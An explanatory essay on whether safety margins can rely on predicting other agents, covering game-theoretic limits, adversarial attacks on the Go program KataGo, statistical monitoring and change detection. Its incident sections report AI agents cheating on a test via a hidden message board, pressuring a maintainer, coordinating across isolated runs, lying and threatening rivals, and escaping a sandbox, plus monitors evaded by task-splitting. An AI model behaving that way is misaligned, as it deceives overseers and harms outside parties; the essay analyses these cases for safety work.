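Foster and Young's proof requires players to optimise exactly. Suppose the stake in matching pennies is a dollar, and B predicts a 51% chance that A will show heads. Tails is then worth 4 cents more to B than heads, so an exact optimiser shows tails every time. A player who shows tails only 60% of the time expects to earn just 1.6 cents less per round. If the probability of showing tails also changes gradually with the forecast, a small forecasting error changes the player's behaviour only slightly, and both players can settle near 50%. Norman points out that stochastic fictitious play, a learning rule of this kind, converges to an approximate equilibrium in repeated matching pennies.

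The conflict that Nachbar found is more robust. His earlier work left open whether players could avoid it by randomising and optimising only approximately. The 2003 paper shows that they can't if the approximation is close enough. This is consistent with stochastic fictitious play, where players assume that their opponents randomise with fixed probabilities. That assumption is false while the opponents are learning, but the players' forecasts still become accurate. A predictor can therefore succeed without a correct hypothesis, although the usual proof that it will succeed no longer applies.

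### An oracle for programs that predict each other

Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing strategies to the players' beliefs can make further additions necessary, without end. If agent 2 adds agent 1's optimal strategy to its list, its beliefs change, and its own optimal strategy may change too. Agent 1's list may not contain that new strategy, and adding it can change agent 1's strategy in turn. The agents also can't predict each other by running each other's programs, because agent 1's program would simulate agent 2's, which would simulate agent 1's, and neither would ever finish.

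Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, break the circle with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves:

1. The user submits a program, an input for it and a probability p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p.
2. If the true probability is above p, the oracle answers yes. If it is below p, and the program is certain to finish, the oracle answers no.
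3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.
4. If the program might run forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, in the same way for every user.

The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above 50%, then does the opposite. If the oracle always returned yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be false. A constant no would also be false, because the program would then always output 1. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, and random answers are permitted at that probability.

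An agent can choose between two moves by asking the oracle which is worth more given the agent's beliefs. If they are worth the same, the agent follows the oracle's random answer. Leike and colleagues show that the strategies available to programs with such an oracle include every computable strategy, and also the optimal strategies of Bayesian agents who consider all the available strategies possible. The strategies these agents consider possible therefore include the ones they themselves use.

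*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) proves that in the repeated games Kalai and Lehrer studied, Bayesian players who know the game and share an oracle eventually play close to an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper lacked a proof for these games. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future each show heads about half the time.

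This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems. Some of the randomised strategies have no deterministic counterpart in the set, so the set isn't broad in Nachbar's sense. Foster and Young's theorem requires that payoffs can be any real numbers, which isn't the case here. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equal in value, which random payoffs would rule out.

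Accurate prediction still isn't enough if the players don't know the game. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always shows heads. Both could win more often by changing, but each believes that any change would very probably lead to zero reward forever, so neither tries. Agents can avoid this trap with Thompson sampling, where they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act on it for a while and then pick again. But Thompson sampling requires experimenting, and a car that experiments near pedestrians may make a mistake it can't undo.

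### Why no practical system has one

A program can approximate a reflective oracle's answers but can't compute them exactly. Leike and colleagues describe a method that starts with a table of rough answers to a few questions and runs the programs those questions are about for a limited number of steps to check that the answers are consistent. It then adds questions and precision, backtracking whenever it reaches a dead end. The answers eventually converge, but there is no general way to tell how close a given answer is to its final value. A car that has to brake within a tenth of a second may therefore have to act on an answer that is still far off.

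The agents must also use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can treat ties and programs that never halt differently. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify, though they suggest it might suit partly cooperative systems. Two rival car makers would have to agree on an oracle in advance, which is already a form of the coordination that learning was supposed to produce.

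Meulemans and colleagues, based mainly at Google, propose an alternative called the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason about worlds containing agents who use the same predictor. They prove that it exists, but their ideal agents start from a Solomonoff prior over all computable worlds, so it is also a theoretical standard, and a car could not run it.

Their agents predict their own actions as well as everyone else's, so they can treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies, each expects the other to choose as it does, and both cooperate. The same reasoning would help two identical cars at the junction. If each assumes the other is as likely to drive on as it is, the best probability of driving on is 1/22, and they crash in 1 of 484 encounters, compared with 1 of 121 in the earlier Nash equilibrium.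 But a car that mistook a rival's software for a copy of its own could badly misjudge what the rival's car would do.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge to a state in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, provided those beliefs contain a grain of truth.

### Margins against an agent that profits from a miss

Suppose a car is trying to pass a vehicle on the left or right, and the other vehicle is trying to block it by choosing the same side, as in the game of matching pennies. If the car's prediction set contains only "left", the car passes on the right, and a blocker who foresees this moves right. If the set contains both sides, it always includes the blocker's choice, but it leaves the car no route. Even if both choose at random and know each other's odds, so neither makes a forecasting error, the car is blocked half the time. A monitor that can inspect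 only one of two logs faces the same problem with an AI agent that wants to hide something in the uninspected log.

Before relying on a safety margin that depends on predicting another agent, engineers should therefore ask whether that agent gains when the prediction fails. Most drivers lose from a crash, so ordinary traffic is more like the narrow road or the junction. In such cases the agents can learn to predict each other, but early encounters remain risky, and some of the equilibria they may reach, including correlated ones, involve crashes.

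Learning agents can mispredict each other's next moves even when an outside observer correctly predicts their long-run behaviour. Foster and Young give the example of fictitious play, in which each player assumes that the opponent's past frequencies will continue and chooses the best reply. In matching pennies, these frequencies converge to 50%, so an observer who predicts "heads half the time" is right about the long run. But the players never randomise. By round 10,000, with equal stakes, each has shown heads within one percentage point of half the time, but is showing the same side about 280 times in a row. Each player's forecast of the next move stays near 50%, even though the opponent's move is certain.

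An observer who knew the programs of two agents playing a game could predict every move. A player with the same knowledge would use it to win, and its different moves would change how the opponent responded. Engineers who test a predictor on recorded encounters are in the observer's position, because their forecasts can't change what the other agents did.

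## How well do past records predict AI agents that are updated or trained against a system?

The theorems in the earlier sections show when a prediction about another agent can fail, but not how often this happens with real AI systems. The evidence is patchy, and little of it concerns safety margins directly. In one study, past records predicted the public ratings of AI agents well a day ahead, but after a new release, prediction intervals of fixed width contained the actual ratings less often. When researchers trained opponents to exploit one system, its perfect record against earlier opponents showed almost nothing about how it would do against the new ones.

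### Forecasting the ratings of AI agents

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, put conformal intervals around forecasts for 50 AI agents, including coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cline. They scored each agent every hour. The score is 35% benchmark results, 25% adoption (mainly downloads and stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), 20% what people write about the agent online, and 20% the state of the project behind it, such as how many reported problems its developers resolve.

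The forecast is very simple. It takes the current score and moves it towards the average by 0.3% of the gap per hour, so an agent that stands at 0.60 when the average is 0.50 gets a forecast of 0.593 for the same time tomorrow. At that 24-hour horizon, coverage differed from the stated level by less than two percentage points, whichever level the researchers chose. The 80% intervals, for example, covered 81% of outcomes and were 0.098 wide. (Gao and colleagues describe how they divided the data between training and calibration, but mention no third portion for testing. If they measured coverage on the calibration data, close agreement would be nearly automatic.)

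A new release breaks exchangeability, because the past errors came from the old version. Adaptive conformal inference didn't foresee the change when the coding agent Windsurf had a new release, but it widened its intervals by 35% within six hours, and they returned to normal over two days. Fixed-width intervals lost coverage, though the paper doesn't report how much.

Coverage also varied widely between agents. For 15 agents on which online sources disagreed strongly, the 80% intervals covered only 64.6% of outcomes. Calibrating this group separately raised its coverage to 80.4% and made its intervals 22% wider on average. The paper's figures are not quite consistent. If the other 35 agents had 80% coverage, as the paper reports, the average over all 50 would be about 75%, but the paper gives 80.4%.

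More importantly, the study forecasts ratings rather than behaviour. A developer could release a version that treats other agents more aggressively, and this might not immediately affect downloads or benchmark results. Gao and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about an agent's score may indicate uncertainty about its behaviour, but they leave that question to future work. Also, nobody was trying to make the forecasts fail.

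### Opponents trained against a fixed system

The best evidence about deliberate opponents comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than any human. When it plans a move, it predicts that its opponent will reply much as it would, and its neural network predicts its chance of winning. Both predictions rest on a record of games against one kind of opponent, because KataGo learned by playing against itself.

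Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, and could query the copy's network for any position but couldn't inspect its weights. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games, even though KataGo was searching 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans. The attacker loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo fails to recognise as being in danger, and then capturing the whole group.

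KataGo's own forecasts gave almost no warning that it would lose. In the games it lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo's developers and two groups of researchers then tried to fix the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the later defences. The table shows how often the attacker won, with KataGo's search per move in brackets.

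| Defence | Attack before the defence | Same attack afterwards | Newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against ending the game too early | 99.9% (none) | 0% | 100% (none) |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 | 97.3% (4,096) | 0 of 50 games (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| More such practice, December 2023 | 97.3% (4,096) | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 97% (4,096) | a few per cent | 81% (512) or 42% (65,536) |

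The first row covers an earlier attack, which tricked KataGo into passing when it was behind on points. A simple rule stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired program and found the ring attack.

The second row shows that a good record can mislead. After KataGo played 50 games without a loss, one could conclude with 95% confidence that its loss rate against that attacker was below 6%. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo was now searching over a hundred times as many positions per move.

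In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to beat every attacker it had practised against. They then trained a fresh attacker from an early starting point, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, and it won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. All these attacks used a ring, and to a human the variants look alike and are about equally easy to defend against. But what KataGo learned about one variant didn't carry over reliably to the next.

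Another attacker found a new trick against the December 2023 version of KataGo. It induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board prevented KataGo from recapturing. This worked in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but less well when it searched more.

The defences still generally increased the compute needed for an attack. Against the program from the nine rounds, the fresh attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make attacks impractical. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they suggest training on a much larger collection of attacks or updating the defence while an opponent is still learning to exploit it. The conference version of their study,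 Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), still concludes that none of the tested defences withstands an attacker that adapts. The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so they don't show how later networks would do.

The experiments are harsher than ordinary traffic because Go is a zero-sum game, which traffic mostly isn't, and because the attackers could practise as long as they liked against a copy that never changed. A company that buys a rival's car could do something similar, though more slowly. Secrecy gives only limited protection, because a Go expert on Wang's team learned the ring trick from game records and then won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running.

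### When copies fail together

A miss rate for one agent does not determine how often a group will fail. Suppose 20 agents each miss 1% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one of them misses is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If the agents are copies of one model that respond identically to the same situation, they all miss or none does:

| | 20 independent agents | 20 identical copies |
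|---|---|---|
| Average number of misses | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| At least one miss | 18% | 1% |
| All 20 miss | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1% |

Copies are safer when a single miss would be a disaster, but they are far more dangerous when the system can absorb a few misses and not twenty at once.

Copies of the same monitor make especially poor backups for each other. If three monitors each miss 1% of harmful actions, all three will miss the same action about once in a million if their errors are independent, and once in a hundred if the monitors behave identically. Real copies fall in between, because they see different inputs and choose their outputs partly at random. But if even half of each monitor's misses are actions that all three miss, they will all fail about once in 200, which is 5,000 times as often as if their errors were independent.

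A record is also less informative when the agents in it tend to fail in the same way. If the 29 encounters without a miss in the earlier test all involved copies of one model reacting to the same scene, they might provide only as much evidence as a single encounter. A single update to another company's software may also change every car that runs it at once.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the problem that agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. It distinguishes this from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently. Using different models would reduce monoculture collapse but might leave conformity bias.

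The Go experiments show roughly how much using different models helps. Without further training, the attacker that beat KataGo in 97.3% of games won 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It won 2.5% against a program that Tseng and colleagues had built on a different type of neural network. Variety was therefore a good defence against an unchanged attack. But after the researchers adapted the attacker to the new type of network, it won 78% of games, and the human expert also used the ring trick to beat Leela Zero. If a mixed group of models all fail at once, the cause is more likely to be an opponent that looked for a shared weakness than an accident.

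### Incidents among language-model agents

Language-model agents use a model like those behind chatbots to carry out tasks with software tools. Groups of these agents have already caused incidents. Anderson (2026) reviews three of them for the Cooperative AI Foundation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

In the first, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. OpenAI researchers described the case in August 2026. The agents had used file names in a compromised internal system as a hidden message board, where they exchanged ways of breaking in. In its written reasoning, one agent cited its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

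In the second incident, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model also used public code repositories to coordinate between test runs that were meant to be separate. In the third, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate Claude agents, so neither Claude's refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring stopped it.

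In all three cases, a record of single agents on single tasks would have missed something important. An agent working alone has no message board to read, and a harmless subtask looks the same whether or not it is part of an attack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and co-authors, had warned of dangerous capabilities or goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual", a phrase Anderson quotes.

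It is less clear that the OpenAI agents corrupted one another. Anderson points out that an agent would probably not have found the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents on the board may have been the ones most inclined to misbehave. OpenAI also ran these tests under unusual conditions, with its monitoring turned off and models that refused fewer hacking requests.

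Anderson also describes how a change in training altered a model's treatment of its competitors. In Vending Bench Arena, where AI agents run competing simulated businesses, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to make the model resist hostile agents. When the company left that training out for a later model, Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. A competitor that used either version's record to predict the other's behaviour would have been wrong. This is an example of the retrained agent in the earlier counterexample, though the evidence comes from a simulated market and doesn't include a miss rate.

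Anderson's other conclusions are forecasts. Anderson expects groups of rogue agents will tend to pursue more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others. The OpenAI case supports this only partly. The agents did seek each other out when they were stuck, but only to get the answers to a test. Anderson also expects failures to spread through shared environments, such as a code base that thousands of copies of an agent read. That would produce the correlated misses in the right-hand column of the table, but nobody has yet measured how strong the correlation is.

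### Incidents without a rate

Engineers can't calculate a miss rate from such incidents unless they know how many opportunities there were. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four further cases, in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

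Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no other case as severe.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Estimating how likely a model is to break into a real system when it can would require counting only the runs in which the model was actually connected and had a reason to attack something. Neither rate does this, because the larger collection deliberately included many runs with no such opportunity, and the smaller one consisted of runs in which Anthropic believed the model could have had internet access. Even a rate based on the right runs would apply only to those models, in tests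 without their usual safeguards.

### What outside reviewers made of Anthropic's evidence

AI companies also use past records to predict how their own models will behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, a model acting on goals its developers didn't intend. The company rated this risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

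Anthropic argues, in part, that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of those models. It acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, in which case the record covers only its behaviour in tests.

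Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

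How long the reviewers' conclusion will hold depends on their reason for it. The argument that a model is safe because it can't do much harm doesn't require predicting what the model will choose to do, but it weakens as models become more capable. An argument based on past good behavior could apply to the next model, but only if the record is a good guide to that model, which the reviewers doubted.

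Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

Several lines of evidence can also fail together, as copies of a model can. Suppose the experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones each have a 10% chance of being misleading. The chance that both mislead is 1% if they are independent, but 10% if both would mislead for the same reason, for instance because all the models recognised the tests. Anderson considers Anthropic's assessment of present risk broadly reasonable, but thinks it underestimates how many copies of a model could go wrong at once.

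## How can a failing margin be noticed in time?

Engineers can check whether an old safety record still holds by counting, while the car drives, how often other agents leave its prediction sets, and raising an alarm when this happens too often. Suppose the allowed miss rate is 10% and the true rate has jumped to 30%. Even a test designed for exactly this jump, with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, needs about 30 encounters, including nine misses, to detect it. That is quick if a miss causes hard braking, but far too slow if it causes a death. No such test can detect a change in encounters that the car avoids or doesn't record.

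### Betting against the guarantee

An ordinary significance test can give a false alarm each time someone runs it, so engineers who run a 1% test after every encounter will almost certainly get one eventually. Scientists make the same mistake. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

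The remedy is to imagine a gambler who bets against the guarantee. She starts with €1 and stakes all her money on every encounter. A miss multiplies it by 3 and a hit by 7/9. If the miss rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so she can expect to break even. If the miss rate is lower, she can expect to lose money.

Statisticians call her money a test martingale because it starts at 1, never becomes negative and stays the same on average if the miss rate is 10%. The amount she holds at any moment is an e-value, a number whose expected value is at most 1 if the guarantee holds. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the guarantee.

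If the guarantee holds, the chance that she ever reaches €100 is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality (1939). Suppose she stops betting as soon as she has €100. If she got there more than 1% of the time, she would end up with more than €1 on average, which can't happen if the guarantee holds. Engineers can therefore check her money after every encounter, for as long as the car is in service, and raise an alarm if it reaches €100.

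The factors 3 and 7/9 are 30%/10% and 70%/90%, the probability of each result at a 30% miss rate divided by its probability at 10%. As Ramdas and colleagues explain, this ratio is the bet that makes her money grow fastest if the true rate is 30%. The logarithm of her money then rises by an average of

0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln(7/9) = 0.154

per encounter. She needs ln 100 = 4.61, which takes about 30 encounters. Nine misses and 21 hits do in fact turn €1 into €100.48. The table gives the same calculation for other miss rates, each with the best bet for that rate.

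| True miss rate | Encounters until the alarm | Misses by then |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 376 | 56 |
| 20% | 104 | 21 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 |
| 40% | 15 | 6 |

These are best cases because they assume the gambler correctly guesses the new rate in advance. If she prepares for 30% and the true rate is 15%, she tends to lose money and will probably never raise the alarm. She can instead bet half her euro on each rate, but then the successful half has to grow 200-fold instead of 100-fold to raise the alarm. That takes about 34 encounters if the true rate is 30% and 433 if it is 15%.

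For rare disasters, the number of encounters matters less than the number of misses. Suppose the car is allowed to cause one death per million encounters but causes ten. The best test needs about 330,000 encounters and three deaths to detect this. A single death can't trigger the alarm unless the gambler has bet on at least a hundredfold increase. Engineers therefore have to monitor something more frequent and less harmful, such as how often pedestrians leave a 90% tube while the car keeps the much larger distance of a 99.99% tube. This works if small errors become more common along with dangerous ones, but an opponent could make the dangerous errors more common without the small ones.

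### When the change comes late

The example so far assumes that the gambler starts betting at the moment the miss rate rises. If she starts earlier, she loses about 11% of her money in a typical encounter while the margin still holds. After 1,000 of these calm encounters, she needs about 790 more at the 30% miss rate to win back her losses and reach €100, and after a million she needs about 757,000.

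Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that standard methods can have this problem, with delays that grow in proportion to how late the change comes. They solve it by starting a new gambler at every encounter and dividing the initial euro among the gamblers in ever smaller shares. The gambler who starts right after the change has only a tiny stake, but no losses to recover. With the shares from one of their simulations, the alarm in the example comes about 95 encounters after the change if 1,000 calm encounters preceded it, and about 145 after if a million did. They also prove that, for late changes, no method with the same control of false alarms can do substantially better.

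This qualifies a more favourable result from *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), which found detection delays comparable to those of detectors that had rough advance knowledge of the change. Such comparisons depend on how long the test has been running before the change occurs.

If occasional false alarms are acceptable, every new gambler can start with a full euro. Methods of this kind, such as CUSUM (cumulative sum) and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, limit how often false alarms occur on average, rather than the chance of ever having one.

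### Using the size of the errors

A test that counts misses does not distinguish a pedestrian who stays exactly on the predicted path from one who barely stays inside the tube. It can also raise an alarm when nobody's behavior has changed. For example, if an unlucky calibration sample left coverage at 87% from the start, the best test would raise an alarm after about 1,000 encounters.

Conformal test martingales use the whole error instead. For each new encounter, the software calculates the share of all scores so far that are at least as large as the new one. These shares (p-values) are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the encounters are exchangeable, and the gambler wins if they cluster instead.

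*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training programs to predict the quality ratings of white wines, then switching the test data to red wines. At a 1% false-alarm limit, the median delay before an alarm ranged from 29 to 720 wines, depending on what the score measured. A score based only on how much a wine's chemistry differed from the training data was fastest. With one prediction method, a score using the signed error took 70 wines to raise an alarm, while one using the absolute error took 222. Safety margins usually rely on absolute distances, so engineers may want to record the direction of errors as well.

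In some runs, the gambler's money stopped growing before it reached a high value, because each new wine is compared with all the earlier ones, and after enough red wines, red wine looks normal. A monitor on a car could likewise come to classify a more aggressive rival as normal and never raise an alarm.

Many changes are harmless, and an alarm for each would be a nuisance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore monitor the loss itself and ignore changes that don't increase it much. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, keep the conformal martingale but give the old cases new weights. They run two tests in parallel:

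- One looks only at the inputs, such as speed, light and the number of pedestrians. When these change, the software gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones.
- The other looks at prediction errors after this reweighting. If it still raises an alarm, either the new inputs are too unfamiliar for reweighting to help, or the same inputs now lead to different outcomes.

If only the second test reacts, the way inputs lead to outcomes has probably changed. On the road, another company's software update could produce this result.

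In one experiment with medical expenses, the mix of patients changed in a way that made prediction easier. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted one adapted and did not. For harmful changes on three data sets, with a 1% false-alarm limit, the weighted method took 116 to 190 cases on average to detect the change, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 475 to 813. But the slower test checks directly whether there are too many misses, which is closer to what a safety engineer needs to know. When both methods were allowed occasional false alarms, the gap in speed generally narrowed, and on bike-rental data it disappeared.

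Nobody in these data sets reacted to the predictions. The theory behind *WATCH* allows a change to depend on past cases but not on their order, a condition that Prinster and colleagues added later to correct an error in the proof. A driver who responds to what the car did last time violates that condition.

Overlapping predictions also break the guarantee. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, simulated a forecast of the next 96 time steps at every step, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 outcomes. With false alarms limited to 5%, at most three of 60 runs without any change should have raised an alarm, but 58 or 59 did. A car that predicts two seconds ahead ten times a second has the same problem, because consecutive predictions share 19 of 20 steps. Engineers can avoid it by using one score per encounter.

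### Why an alarm may never come

All these tests need to observe the encounters in which the margin fails. The best-studied obstacle comes from medicine, where acting on a prediction can hide whether it was right. A hospital's software predicts which patients will develop septic shock under standard care, and doctors give the high-risk patients antibiotics. Nobody then learns whether those patients would have gone into shock without the antibiotics, and the untreated patients are mostly low-risk. According to *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), a monitor that ignores this can raise false alarms or be unnecessarily slow to raise a real one.

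They show that engineers can still use the untreated patients by comparing patients with the same predicted risk. This works if doctors base their decisions on the prediction and other recorded facts, or if any bias from unrecorded reasons stays constant over time. But this comparison can't detect a change among patients whom doctors always treat. Similarly, a car that no longer passes close to cyclists gets no evidence about what cyclists would do during a close pass. Its forecasts for close passes could become badly wrong while its miss rate stays at 10%.

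Deliberate probing would reveal this. The car, or a test vehicle, would occasionally make a randomly chosen manoeuvre that the planner normally avoids. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* shows that a little probing can be enough in principle. In each round, the software either issues a prediction that nobody will check or requests the true answer. Over a million rounds, it requests the answer in about 1% of them, and its expected coverage falls short of the target by an amount of the same order. One application is a lightweight monitor for language models that passes some inputs on to a human. However, the proof assumes that the opponent fixes its behaviour in advance, so it doesn't cover an agent that reacts to what the software does.

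Probing can also show whether others react to the car at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives a formula for how many random trials this takes. If 10% of pedestrians step out in front of a slow car and 20% in front of a brisk one, the formula gives 98 encounters with each driving style. If the figures are 10% and 11%, it gives about 7,200. With that many encounters, the test detects the difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many. A weak reaction can therefore go undetected in any trial of practical size.

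A mixture of situations can hide a failure even if the car records everything. In the earlier example, the tube covered 97.5% of adults but only 60% of children, and the overall figure was 90%. A single gambler betting on all encounters together would never detect the failure for children. A separate gambler for children would detect it after about 15 encounters with them. If the engineers track 20 groups and want to keep the overall false-alarm chance at 1%, each gambler has to reach €2,000, which takes about 24 encounters with children. A separate gambler for close encounters could detect misses timed for them in the same way.

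The engineers have to choose which groups to monitor. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares monitoring the average, monitoring chosen groups, and checking that predictions aren't overconfident for any group. The last is the most sensitive, but its alarms are hard to interpret because they may concern a tiny group or predictions that were poor from the start.

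No statistical test can give early warning of an agent that behaves normally until a rare occasion. If a rival's car waits in the first 100,000 encounters and then pulls out, the old and new rates fit the record equally well until the crash. Logs of the other company's software versions would help if an update caused the change. Engineers could then start a new gambler with a full euro at each update, which brings the delay back to about 30 encounters, and they could widen the margin before the first miss. If the behaviour was in the software all along, they would instead have to search a copy of the software for situations that trigger it, as the researchers did with KataGo.

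A margin can miss without causing visible harm. In Binny and Dixit's three-vehicle test, the margin missed 40.40% of the time, but collisions were rare. The car therefore has to record every time another vehicle leaves the tube, even when that vehicle swerves away from the car.

An adaptive predictor can also hide the evidence of a change. Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change into 45 forecasting runs. A detector that monitored the errors of the original, frozen model raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of them. The same detector raised no alarms when it monitored the errors of the adapting model, which had already adapted to the change. Adaptive conformal inference has a similar effect because it widens the radius until the miss rate returns to 10%. Engineers should therefore also monitor the radius, or keep a frozen predictor running in the background.

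### After an alarm

The simplest response is to retrain the predictor or recalibrate the margin on recent encounters. To decide which encounters count as recent, Vovk and colleagues suggest running the test backwards from the present until it detects a change, and discarding everything before that point. If the inputs have changed but people react as before, reweighting the old records may be enough.

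Either takes time, because a 90% radius needs at least nine new encounters and a reliable one needs many more. Meanwhile the car needs a fallback, such as driving more slowly, keeping a much wider margin or handing over to a human driver.

But the fallback is also a change of policy, so other agents may react to it. If the car starts to crawl, pedestrians who used to wait may step out, and drivers behind may overtake. The errors recorded before the alarm don't show how large the new ones will be. For this reason, when Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' rule widens a margin, it makes the margin larger than the measured error. But the rule needs a bound on how strongly other agents react, and that bound may no longer be correct after the change that caused the alarm.

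An agent that benefits from a cautious car could also trigger the fallback on purpose by leaving its predicted path nine times in 30 encounters. The 1% limit on false alarms does not prevent this, because the agent really does leave its predicted path.

A bad response to an alarm can do damage even when nothing reacts to that response. In Han and colleagues' experiments, an alarm reset the adapting model's estimate of its own uncertainty and made it learn faster for 50 steps. On weather data, this response turned a three-step disturbance into a breakdown with two of the three forecasting models. Across all runs where the model learned the true values immediately, it broke down in 60 of 450 with the full response and in 1 of 450 without the reset.

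Engineers can gather evidence about a fallback before they need it. If the car uses the fallback at random in 1% of 10,000 ordinary encounters, they get 100 records of how others respond, enough to calibrate a 90% radius for the fallback alone. When the fallback begins, they should restart the monitor with these records, since the earlier ones describe reactions to a different policy. However, these records only cover responses to an occasional cautious car, and people may learn to behave differently if a whole fleet crawls for weeks.

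## What can be guaranteed without predicting the other agents?

An ego agent can guarantee safety without predicting the other agents if it assumes only that they have physical limits and stays clear of everywhere they could reach. This guarantee holds under any software update or hostile strategy, but in a crowd it may leave the ego agent nowhere to go. Less drastic options assume that the other agents follow certain rules, such as never braking harder than a set limit, or that developers restrict how they update their systems. These options rely on the agents or developers complying instead of on prediction, and someone else has to be able to check that they comply.

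### Everywhere a pedestrian could be

Suppose a pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. After 3 seconds they can be anywhere within 6 metres of their starting point, a circle of 113 square metres. After 5 seconds the worst-case radius is 10 metres. By comparison, the margin that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues learned from data for 5-second encounters settled at about 0.78 metres around the predicted position, a circle of 1.9 square metres.

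The smaller margin covers at least 90% of simulated pedestrians who all follow the same formula. The larger one covers any pedestrian who stays within the speed limit, even one chasing the car, and it doesn't use calibration data, which could go out of date.

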